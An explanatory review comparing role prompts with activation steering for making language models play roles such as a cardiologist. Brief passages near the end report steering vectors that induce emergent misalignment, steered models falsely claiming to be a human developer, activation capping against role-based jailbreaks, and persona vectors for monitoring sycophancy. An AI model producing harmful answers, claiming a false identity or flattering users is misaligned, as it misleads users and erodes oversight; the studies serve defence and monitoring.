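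Prompting still worked clearly better than steering for formatting and language rules in some models. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of these rules when they were in the prompt and 71.9% with the best form of steering. In two of the other three models, the best form of steering did slightly better than the prompt. Some rules contain a detail, such as the number of sections, and a single vector for "sections" can't specify three rather than five. A developer's instructions to a medical chatbot usually contain many such details, such as which emergency number to give.

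Trained vectors also require a working prompt to copy and many sample answers. They are more a way to store a prompt's effect, at an adjustable strength, than a replacement for writing a prompt.

### Prompt and vector together

A developer can also use both methods at once. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues added the role vector at low strength to a model that already had a role prompt. In five of the seven combinations of model and temperature, some strength kept the text coherent, and the success rate rose by 5.0 to 7.8 points over the prompt alone. In the other two, the text was incoherent at every strength they tried.

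The gain came from out-of-domain questions. On Qwen, success on these rose from 25.6% to 34.9%, while in-domain success stayed at 80.0%. That makes the combination less useful than the overall figure suggests, because someone who asks a cardiology chatbot for a pasta recipe may not want the answer to focus more on cardiology.

Longer answers account for some of the effect on Llama. Among out-of-domain pairs in which the combined answer was no longer than the prompted one, the combined answer's advantage at temperature 0 shrank from 10.0 points to 1.8, which could be due to chance. On Qwen, the advantage remained after the same check, but the text was slightly worse, and the share of answers below the coherence threshold rose from 3.1% to 9.8%.

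Heyman and Vandeputte found larger gains on formatting and language rules. Mistral 7B followed 61.8% of the rules with the prompt alone and 85.5% when they added a varying vector at one layer, but coherence dropped from 81.5 to 75.5. On Gemma 2 9B, the share rose from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. Combining the two methods seems to work best where the prompt alone leaves room for improvement. A stronger prompt, such as one that states the role or rule twice, might achieve some of the same gain, but neither study made that comparison.

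### Thirty turns of conversation

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also tested whether steering avoids the dilution of a role prompt in long conversations. They ran 18 conversations of 30 turns for each condition. Average role expression, from 0 to 3, changed as follows:

| Condition | Qwen, turns 1–5 | Qwen, turns 26–30 | Llama, turns 1–5 | Llama, turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.11 |
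| Role vector | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Prompt and vector | 2.62 | 2.21 | 2.44 | 2.24 |

On Qwen, the role faded under every condition. It faded slightly more slowly with the vector than with the prompt, but the difference in slope could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The combination of the two started well ahead, declined faster than the prompt alone and finished at about the same level. On Llama, the vector's slower decline probably reflects its weak start. Its success rate had less room to fall because only 11.1% of its answers succeeded on the first turn, compared with 44.4% for the prompt.

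The one hint in steering's favour is that, over Qwen's last five turns, steered answers succeeded 13.3 percentage points more often than prompted ones (p = 0.044). Sampedro Mazon and colleagues chose that window after seeing their first results, and they call the difference suggestive. Prompted answers also reached the length limit more often late in the conversation, which counted as failure, but the difference remained without those turns. With only 18 conversations per condition, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

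It is unclear why the role fades when the steering strength stays constant. In the standard setup, the model processed its earlier answers without the steering vector at each new turn. When Sampedro Mazon and colleagues instead kept the steered activations from earlier turns, the role faded at a similar rate. Perhaps the growing conversation draws the model back towards its default manner. A developer could repeat the role prompt every few turns, a simple remedy that the study did not test.

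## How reliable each method is

Steering can make a model's text worse and impair unrelated skills, and on some questions it has the opposite of the intended effect. A role prompt rarely does that much damage, but its effect depends on its exact wording and can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

### The limits of a stronger push

As Bas and Novak raised the steering strength, expression of the target behaviour rose to a peak at a low to moderate strength and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. The decline in expression is probably due to the loss of coherence, since a grader can't recognise a cardiologist in sentences that no longer make sense.

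Vectors made from more examples can work at higher strengths. For a vegan persona, results from vectors made from a few examples peaked at low strengths, while results from vectors made from more examples kept improving at higher ones. Averaging over more examples cancels out more irrelevant differences, so the vector probably does less harm at any given strength.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They measured how strongly each answer expressed a target concept, and each method's side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, maths, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. On both models, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a tailored prompt also had larger side effects overall.

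The results for four methods on Gemma 2 2B were as follows. All the scales run from 0 to 2, and the other languages were Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish:

| Method | Expression gained, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fixed one-line prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
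| Varying vectors, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Heyman and Vandeputte's varying vectors expressed the concept most strongly, but they reduced relevance in English over four times as much as the tailored prompt did. The plain difference of averages did badly even in English, and it reduced fluency more than twice as much in other languages. A developer building for patients who write in Spanish should therefore test a vector in Spanish.

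The overall comparison weights eleven side effects equally, so someone who cares about only one could rank the methods differently. Some steering methods beat the tailored prompt on individual skills. The concepts also came from a catalogue of sparse autoencoder features, not a list of occupations.

Weak steering sometimes improved scores on tasks unrelated to the target concept, and reversing the vector removed those gains or turned them into losses. The nurse vector's success in maths may have been a similar accident.

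### Losses in accuracy

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. It turns a plain request, such as "be empathetic", into changes to sparse autoencoder features. They tried 14 manners on 171 MMLU questions and let the models reason before answering. GPT-4o mini graded how well each reply showed the requested manner, from 1 to 5:

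| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, manner | Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy (%) | Llama 3.3 70B, manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.1 | 2.78 | 85.5 | 3.09 |
| Prompt | 66.2 | 2.98 | 86.9 | 3.11 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3 | 3.34 | 73.4 | 3.57 |
| Both | 52.9 | 3.86 | 79.0 | 3.33 |

Accuracy was lower with steering than with prompting, by 19.9 points in the smaller model and 13.5 points in the larger one. On a five-point scale, coherence fell from 4.62 to 2.24 in the smaller model and from 4.94 to 3.89 in the larger one.

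The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the style the model was steered toward. Steering the smaller model to be educational cut its accuracy to 24.7%, about the level of guessing among four options, while steering it to be concise left accuracy at 60.8%. Losses were fairly modest for styles the models already used on exam questions, such as professional and technical. That is mildly encouraging for a cardiologist role, but it also means steering has less to add.

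These results probably overstate the harm that steering unavoidably does. Sprejer and colleagues tested one tool at its default strength, and a lower strength might have done less harm. They also counted a reply as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer, although most such replies were incoherent anyway. The prompt barely changed the larger model's manner (3.09 to 3.11), so it is unsurprising that it did so little damage.

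Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, asked how much steering a model can take within a fixed limit on lost accuracy. He tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

1. He built a vector for each behaviour and chose the layer where it had the most effect.
2. At that layer, he tried several strengths and measured accuracy on MMLU, a science test and a common-sense test.
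3. He kept the most effective strength that stayed within the limit on all three tests, after allowing for sampling error.
4. He then fixed the settings and checked both the behaviour and the accuracy on new questions.

Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases. With a limit of one percentage point, 32 cases had no usable steering strength, and only 9 of the other 24 passed both checks on new questions (37.5%). With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed (72.7%), and with five points, 43 of 56 did (76.8%). The effect on behaviour was quite dependable, since 23 of the 24 vectors chosen under the one-point limit still changed it as intended.

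Some vectors may fail the one-point limit because of sampling error rather than a real drop in accuracy. Suppose a vector corrects the answers to 60 of 1,500 questions and makes 60 others wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the estimated range for the change extends more than a point below zero, so the vector fails. Raj acknowledges that the strictest limit is sensitive to sampling error.

A more serious problem is that vectors that passed the three tests could still weaken other skills. The vectors chosen under the three-point limit lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths test, by 10.2 points on average. Each result came from only 64 questions, and 14 of the 56 results showed a clear loss individually, but the average loss is too large to ignore. A developer who tested a cardiologist vector only on medical knowledge could miss that it had made the model worse at the arithmetic needed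 to work out a dose.

### Questions that move the wrong way

Even a vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on individual questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, gave an early warning of this, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B and 40 sets of two-option questions. At seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they measured the model's preference for the answer that matched the target behaviour:

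preference = score of the matching answer − score of the other answer

The slope of a straight line fitted to the results measured how well steering worked. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is meant to encourage.

A vector can work backwards on half the questions and still have a positive average slope. For example, if raising the strength by 1 raises the preference by 3 on one question and lowers it by 1 on another, the average slope is +1. In several of the 40 sets, almost half the questions had a negative slope.

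The answer format explained part of the problem. Some sets were easier to steer when the matching answer was A and others when it was B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training examples. Vectors also tended to work worse when they added instructions to the prompt, which matters for any chatbot with a system prompt.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) later confirmed the problem in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven had the intended effect on average but often had the reverse effect on individual questions, and none was clearly best. Steering worked better when the differences between the paired activations pointed in similar directions, which suggests a way to predict when it will be unreliable.

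A researcher can check this agreement before steering by computing cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the worked cardiologist example, the two differences were (3, 1, 3) and (3, −1, 5). Their cosine similarity is 23 / (√19 × √35), or about 0.89, so they agree well. If real training questions gave values near zero, there might be no single cardiologist direction.

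Another possible warning sign, a small distance between the two groups of activations, has less support. Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the groups were further apart, but Bas and Novak found no such relationship across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045).

Raj's vectors raised or lowered the probability of the matching answer by 12.4 points on new questions, almost exactly as much as during tuning. This is good evidence that average effects carry over to similar questions. It doesn't rule out the opposite effect on individual questions, because he averaged over all the questions for each behaviour.

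### Settings that don't carry over

The best layer to steer varies between models. In Raj's three 32-layer models, the chosen layers were all between a third and just over halfway through. In Qwen2.5 7B, they were about two-thirds of the way through, so steering at the usual middle layers would have missed them.

Whole methods can also fail on a new model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. None of the methods uses role vectors, so the study doesn't show how often a role vector would fail, but it is a reason to retest one on each model.

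The little evidence on sampling temperature is inconsistent. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' role vectors worked best at the highest temperature in Qwen but only at temperature 0 in Llama.

A vector that works on multiple-choice questions may also fail when the model writes freely. Raj had GPT-5.6 Sol grade open-ended answers from 0 to 4. Sycophancy scores changed as expected, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. But the score for making things up rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the model was steered up or down, so steering meant to reduce it seems, if anything, to have increased it slightly.

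Steering can also change a model's behavior well outside the target task. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) made vectors from models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of unsafe example. These vectors led the original models to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, with a severity that depended on the steering strength, layer and model. A cardiologist vector comes from ordinary medical answers, so there is no particular reason to expect it to have this effect, but a developer should still run general safety tests on a steered chatbot.

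### Five ways to ask for the same role

Small changes in wording can make a large difference to a role prompt. Wang and colleagues reported the accuracy of all five versions of each of their role prompts. These are the three widest gaps they found when the prompt contained no worked examples, followed by the narrowest (accuracy in %):

| Model and question set | No examples: worst version | No examples: best version | Four examples: worst version | Four examples: best version |
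|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SVAMP | 63.5 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CSQA | 16.2 | 27.3 | 71.8 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SVAMP | 44.1 | 55.1 | 43.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 34.0 | 38.1 | 52.4 | 54.5 |

Gemma 2 9B scored 75.3% on SVAMP when prompted as a "world-renowned mathematics teacher" and 63.5% when prompted as a "respected mathematics professor". This doesn't show that teacher prompts work better than professor prompts, or that mentioning fame helps, because on GSM8K the world-renowned teacher prompt was the best of the five versions for Gemma 2 9B and the worst for Llama.

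Adding four worked examples reduced the standard deviation across the five versions from 1.5–4.6 points to 0.2–0.8 points. Much of the variation probably came from whether the model gave a usable answer, as with the gains from steering in the same study. Irrelevant details such as a name can also shift accuracy, so a developer should keep a role prompt short and test several versions.

Wang and colleagues' results don't establish their claim that steering is more stable than prompting. They published the spread of scores across five prompts but only one score for each steered condition. They also set the steering strength separately for each task and note that small changes to the settings made a significant difference in Llama. Choosing a strength therefore seems as delicate as wording a prompt.

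### Instructions that fade

A model may follow its system prompt closely at first but less closely later. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) calls this instruction drift and gives an example from GPT-3.5 Turbo. It attributes the drift to attention decay, in which the model's attention to the system prompt weakens as the conversation grows.

A token's attention weights over earlier text always add up to one. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 50-token role prompt would get 10% of it in a 500-token conversation and 1% in a 5,000-token one. Real models don't spread attention evenly, but the study still measured a strong decay in attention to the role prompt.

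Attention decay may not be the whole explanation. In the 30-turn conversations that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran with Qwen, the role faded slightly with both the prompt and the vector, even though the vector doesn't depend on attention to a system prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and current commercial models may hold a role for longer.

### Signs and remedies

Most of these failures are easy to miss in a short demonstration, but each leaves a sign that a developer can test for:

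| Method | Failure | Sign | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Push too strong | Repetitive or off-topic text | Lower the strength, or build the vector from more examples |
| Steering | Hidden loss of skill | Fluent answers but lower scores on unrelated tests | Test skills that played no part in the tuning |
| Steering | Reversal on some questions | Good average, but some answers move away from the role | Measure each question separately and check that the training differences agree |
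| Steering | Wrong layer or strength | Little effect on a new model or task | Repeat the search for that model and task |
| Role prompt | Sensitivity to wording | Scores change between paraphrases | Test several versions and show the answer format |
| Role prompt | Drift | Later answers lose the role | Repeat the role prompt during the conversation |

Researchers have also proposed gentler forms of steering, such as *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates the activations instead of adding a vector to them, so their length doesn't change. Accuracy on general tests mostly held up at every angle, except in Qwen2.5 3B, which lost accuracy over about a third of the circle. But rotation doesn't guarantee a good result. Yang and colleagues included another rotation method among those that need no training, and that group generally had worse side effects relative to the expression it achieved.

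The method also matters in larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three ways of steering models towards honesty or compassion. On Llama 3.3 70B, one method lowered scores on three general benchmarks at its normal settings, and another preserved them best. The third hurt performance when steering towards honesty because the activations for ordinary questions fell near or below the boundary it used for honesty.

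The 2024 study of drift proposes a fix called split-softmax, which increases the model's attention to the system prompt as it runs. It balanced instruction-following and general performance better than the two alternatives tested. But it requires access to the model's internals, so users of commercial chatbots can't apply it.

### Who can use each method

Because role prompts need only text, researchers have tested them on recent commercial models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so most of the evidence on role vectors comes from open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The main exceptions are Kelkar and colleagues' tests of sycophancy in models with 27 and 32 billion parameters.

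Kassis found that a full professional profile didn't help Gemini 3.8 Flash, whereas Potertì and colleagues' doctor vector raised Gemma 2 9B's score on a medical exam from 52% to 55%. These results don't show which method is better, because the models are so different. Gemma had far more room to improve, so a prompt might have helped it just as much, and a vector might have done nothing for Gemini.

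Comparisons within one small model are fairer, but they may not apply to larger ones. Wang and colleagues point out that small models often struggle with complex instructions, so prompts would look worse in these comparisons than on a current commercial model. Steering may also harm larger models less, since Auto Steer reduced accuracy less in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion-parameter one. But that is only one pair of models, and Sprejer and colleagues suggest that the tool's default steering strengths could explain the difference.

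## What role vectors reveal about the model

Wang and colleagues argue that role prompts give little insight into a model's reasoning, while their steering method reveals why playing a role improves it. The claim that steering is more interpretable than prompting can mean several things, which need different evidence. For a cardiologist vector, it could mean any of these:

- **The vector is readable.** A researcher can tell from the activations along it whether the model is playing a cardiologist.
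- **The label is right.** The vector represents cardiologists, and not heart disease, formal English or long answers.
- **The model uses it.** When a prompt makes the model play a cardiologist, later layers rely on this direction to produce the answer.

There is good evidence that role vectors are readable, but much less that their labels are right or that models use them.

### Thirty copies of each vector

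Sampedro Mazon and colleagues rebuilt the vector for each of their six occupations 30 times and compared the copies by cosine similarity. At temperatures above 0, where the model's answers differ from run to run, copies of the same role's vector had an average similarity of 0.90 to 0.98 in Qwen and 0.91 to 0.97 in Llama. Every copy was closer to the average of its own role's other copies than to the average for any other role.

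Randomness in the answers therefore has little effect on the vectors. The wording of the prompt might have more, but its effect is untested because the copies all came from the same questions and role prompts. A harder test would describe the same lawyer in different words and check whether the vector stayed the same.

The team also checked whether similar occupations have distinct vectors. A mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law know much of the same law but approach it differently. The angle between their vectors was 49–53° in Qwen, depending on the layer, and 37° in Llama. Identical directions are 0° apart, and random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90° apart, so the vectors overlap a good deal but are clearly distinct. In both models, the law professor's vector was slightly closer to the lawyer's than to a general professor's, which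 suggests that sharing a field brings two roles closer than sharing a job does.

Finally, the researchers built separate vectors from each role's in-domain and out-of-domain questions. The two kinds of vector for the same role had an average similarity of 0.79 in Qwen and 0.77 in Llama, compared with 0.37 and 0.55 for vectors from different roles. This suggests that a lawyer vector, for example, represents more than legal subject matter. The exception was Llama's cashier, for which only 3 of the 30 out-of-domain vectors at one temperature were closest to the role's in-domain average.

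### The part that all roles share

A role vector is a small change to a model's activations. In both models, the activations with and without a role prompt pointed in almost the same direction (similarity 0.98–0.99), and the difference between them was about a tenth as long as a typical activation. Much of that difference was the same for every role.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues averaged the six role vectors to find a shared direction, then measured how much of each vector's squared length lay along it. They used squared length because the squares of perpendicular parts add up to the square of the whole. The cardiologist vector in the earlier example was (3, 0, 4), with a squared length of 25. If every role raised the first number by 3, the shared part would be (3, 0, 0) and would account for 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length. In the real vectors, the shared part accounted for 36–76%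 in Qwen and 65–84% in Llama.

Removing it made the roles much easier to tell apart:

| Measure | Qwen, whole vector | Qwen, shared part removed | Llama, whole vector | Llama, shared part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between mergers lawyer and law professor | 49–53° | 78–80° | 37° | 76° |
| Angle between general professor and law professor | 54–58° | 85–87° | 42° | 84° |
| Similarity of in-domain and out-of-domain vectors, same role | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
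| Similarity of in-domain and out-of-domain vectors, different roles | 0.37 | −0.11 | 0.55 | −0.07 |

The angles are wider partly because subtracting the average of six vectors pushes them apart whatever they represent. But the subtraction also fixed an error, because all of Llama's cashier vectors then matched the cashier.

The shared part of the vector does little to convey a particular role. Steering Qwen with that part alone raised the success rate by 4.4 points, only slightly more than the 2.4 points from a random vector. Steering with the rest of the vector raised it by 16.9 points, and steering with the whole vector raised it by 22.8.

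This is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a role by measuring how far the activations lie along its vector. In the worked example, the reading on the cardiologist vector was 1.4 by default and 6.4 with the cardiologist prompt. Suppose a pirate prompt adds (3, 4, 0) to the default activations. It has only the shared part in common with the cardiologist prompt, but it still raises the reading to 3.2. A moderately high reading might therefore mean only that the model is playing some role.

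### Readable vectors that barely steer

Llama's vectors passed nearly all the same tests as Qwen's, but adding them barely changed how Llama answered. In a wider search, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tried 103 combinations of layer and strength on Llama, and none raised average role expression above the unsteered level, compared with 37 of 70 combinations on Qwen. A stable, distinct vector therefore may not change the model's answers much, and finding out whether it does requires steering the model with it.

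The Llama result doesn't rule out that the model uses these directions at other layers, in combination with other directions, or while it processes the prompt, when no steering was applied.

Success on Qwen also doesn't establish whether the model normally uses the role vectors. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an intervention can act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A more direct test would keep the lawyer prompt and ablate the lawyer vector. If the answers then stopped sounding like a lawyer's but remained coherent, the model probably relied on that direction. Potertì and colleagues ablated their vectors, but without a role prompt, and they measured accuracy rather than role expression.

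Activations can also reveal an effect of the role prompt that a grader who saw only the answers might miss. On questions outside a role's field, no more than 35% of answers fully expressed the role under any condition, but the vectors built from those questions still pointed to the right role for all six occupations in Qwen and five of the six in Llama.

The layer where a role is easiest to detect may not be the best place to change it. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared ethical and political personas in several models and found large differences only in the final third of the layers. In Llama, the six occupations were most distinct at layers 23 to 27, but Sampedro Mazon and colleagues got their best steering results at layer 12, which left more layers to process the change.

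### Asking the model what a symbol means

Researchers who have found a readable vector can investigate what it represents by steering the model with it and asking the model questions. Potertì and colleagues asked steered models to explain the symbol ♦. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly identified the symbol as a "Heavy Large Circle". With the chemist vector, it described a chemical radical or functional group.

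Chemistry clearly influenced the second answer, but nothing in it refers to a chemist, so the vector might represent only the subject.

Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the answers and was told which role to look for, which makes a generous verdict more likely. Asking Claude to pick the role from all 29 would have been a stricter test. Even when told the role, Claude recognised it for only 30% of the helpful vectors in the best model.

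The method can also miss a correct label. Potertì and colleagues note that it often brings out the general idea behind a vector without naming it. They accept that the exact meaning of their vectors remains uncertain, and use "role direction" as a functional term.

They nevertheless present their results as support for the linear representation hypothesis, on the grounds that a single direction seems to represent a whole profession. Their counts make this less convincing, because in Gemma 2 9B, 1,217 vectors from different layers and token positions improved accuracy in the role's field, about 42 per role. Some may be versions of the same direction at different depths, but the experiment doesn't identify one direction for a role such as chemist.

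A vector can also include unwanted habits. More than a quarter of the temperature-0 answers used to build Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' Llama vectors named the role outright. When they rebuilt the vectors without these answers, the new lawyer vector pointed about 19° away from the original. Removing the answers also changed the mix of questions, which caused some of the shift, but the original vector probably represented the habit of announcing a profession as well as the profession.

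### What the maths teacher's features respond to

A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed reading because each of its features can be labelled separately. Wang and colleagues looked up the features behind their role vectors on Neuronpedia, which lists the tokens that each feature makes more or less likely. The top feature for the maths teacher role made tokens such as "Math" and "mathematics" more likely, and the top feature for the quiz contestant role did the same for "quiz", "trivia" and "contestants".

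They list 11 features for the maths teacher in Gemma 2 9B and 8 for the quiz contestant in Gemma 2 2B. Many of the labels echo words from the role prompts:

| Role | Label | Features | Similar words in the role prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths teacher | Mathematics | 1 | Yes |
| Maths teacher | Tutoring, teaching | 3 | Yes |
| Maths teacher | Problem solving | 3 | Yes |
| Maths teacher | Thinking, reasoning | 1 | No |
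| Maths teacher | Formulas, equations | 1 | No |
| Maths teacher | Programming | 1 | No |
| Maths teacher | Calculus | 1 | No |
| Quiz contestant | Quiz | 1 | Yes |
| Quiz contestant | Contestant | 1 | Yes |
| Quiz contestant | Contest, competition, exams | 2 | Yes |
| Quiz contestant | Host | 1 | Yes |
| Quiz contestant | General | 1 | Yes |
| Quiz contestant | Reality | 1 | No |
| Quiz contestant | Thinking, focus | 1 | No |

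These echoes are unsurprising, because Wang and colleagues averaged each feature over all the input's tokens, including those of the role prompt. A feature that simply responds to the word "quiz" would get a high score. The vector even includes a "host" feature, although the prompts make the user the host and the model the contestant.

The features for formulas, calculus and programming come closest to expertise, because they concern subject matter that the prompts don't mention. But the test questions were school arithmetic, which doesn't require calculus or programming. The teaching features are more likely to affect how the model explains its answer, and the problem-solving features are more likely to affect how it sets out its working. Each vector used 15 features, so the list leaves out at least four from the maths vector and seven from the quiz vector.

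Wang and colleagues suggest that features such as "reality" and "general" help the model retrieve everyday knowledge. This is unlikely for the quiz features they list, which came from the last of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. No later layer could use those features to retrieve knowledge, so a "quiz" feature there could do little more than make the model more likely to output "quiz" and related words.

The steered answers fit this simpler account. In all six published examples from SVAMP, the steered model began with a remark such as "Math is a process" before solving the problem, and the unsteered model never did. Making the word "Math" more likely may have produced the opening sentence, and that sentence may have led the model to work more carefully. Starting the unsteered model's answers with the same sentence would test this. If accuracy rose just as much, the features would have improved the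 answers through a useful opening line rather than mathematical expertise.

### Professionals and the default assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how roles relate to the character that a chatbot plays by default. They mapped 275 roles, from lawyers and consultants to ghosts and whales, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they used five prompts and asked 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. They averaged the activations from answers in which the model took on the role, then looked for the direction along which the averages varied most.

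In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts at one end to consultants, reviewers and analysts at the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional end. On a scale from 0 to 1 set by the two most extreme roles, it was within 0.03 of that end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis itself by a simpler subtraction that gives a similar direction:

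assistant axis = mean(default assistant) − mean(all roles)

Professional roles are therefore already close to the model's default behaviour. In Gemma, "specialist" was among the five roles most similar to the default assistant. This supports the sceptics' argument that telling a chatbot it is an expert changes little. The support is only indirect, because the questions elicited attitudes rather than knowledge.

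Roles at the same point on the axis can also produce very different behavior. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

The shared part of Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' vectors may be roughly the same direction, reversed. They subtracted the default from each role and averaged the results, which is the formula above with the sign flipped and only six roles. If the directions do match, most of a role vector's squared length may represent a move away from the default assistant, and only the rest would be specific to a role such as lawyer or cashier. They suggest comparing the two directions but did not do so.

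Steering experiments show that the axis affects behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested 50 roles near the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, the models usually offered professional help while still identifying themselves as AI. Steering the activations away from the assistant made the models more likely to claim another identity. Qwen, in the role of a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose. A cardiology chatbot whose activations shifted the same way might claim years of medical practice, which would give its advice unearned authority.

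The researchers also used the axis to keep models in their default character. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations only when the reading falls below a minimum, τ:

h′ = h − u·min(u·h − τ, 0)

Here u is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1. If τ is 3, the method adds 2u to raise a reading of 1 to 3, and leaves a reading of 5 unchanged. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four tests of general ability. The team chose the settings using the same tests, so the results might be slightly worse on new ones.

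The axis also seems to predate assistant training, at least in part. When Lu and colleagues added it to base models, the models became more likely to complete "My job is to" the way a therapist or consultant would. Developers may therefore have built the assistant largely from representations of helpful professionals that the model had already learned from its training text. This would help explain why also telling the assistant to be a professional adds so little.

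### One trait, several vectors

Suppose a hospital wants to monitor how cautious its cardiology chatbot is. It could build a caution vector from the default assistant and use it to measure caution while the chatbot plays a cardiologist. This works only if the model represents caution in the same way in both roles.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compared vectors for traits such as assertiveness, built first from the default assistant and then while the model played other personas. The same trait had a different vector under each persona. These differences corresponded to differences in how the vectors steered the model and how well classifiers could detect the trait. Vectors from the default assistant may therefore become less reliable as a model moves away from that role. A cardiologist role is probably close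 enough to the assistant for the effect to be small, but a hospital using these vectors would need to check.

Some vectors do carry over between personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, also from ICML 2026, trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. A single preference vector tracked the models' choices even when different prompts changed what they preferred, so the personas seemed to share a way of representing preference. A trait may lack such a shared representation, so each vector needs to be tested under the role in which it will be used.

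### Using a vector to check a prompt

Unlike a role vector, a role prompt is readable, but you can't tell from its wording how it will affect the model. For example, Gemma 2 9B's arithmetic scores differed by almost 12 points between two similar descriptions of a maths expert.

A developer can keep the prompt and use a vector only to measure the prompt's effect. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* tested system prompts that encouraged personality traits to different degrees and measured how strongly each prompt activated the matching vector. Anthropic suggests that such measurements could also help users. For example, strong activation of the sycophancy vector might warn them that they aren't getting a straight answer.

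*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) similarly argues for using persona vectors to study what training has produced, rather than to adjust behavior. In its tests of 17 clinical traits, what came naturally to the models matched what experts considered desirable for 16. If that holds for cardiology, a role prompt has few desirable clinical traits left to add. The paper also warns against concluding too much from a failed search for a trait direction. The standard method missed one direction that the researchers found by transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned model.

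To check a cardiologist prompt in this way, a developer could:

1. Build the cardiologist vector from several differently worded prompts, leaving out the one under test. Otherwise the reading may only confirm that the familiar words are present.
2. Remove the part that the vector shares with other roles.
3. Take readings on new questions with the prompt under test, with no role, and with an unrelated role such as an earthquake engineer.

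If the cardiologist prompt gives a clearly higher reading than the other two conditions, it has probably moved the model towards that role in particular. The developer would still have to check the medical content, because a wrong answer that sounds like a cardiologist's could produce an equally high reading.
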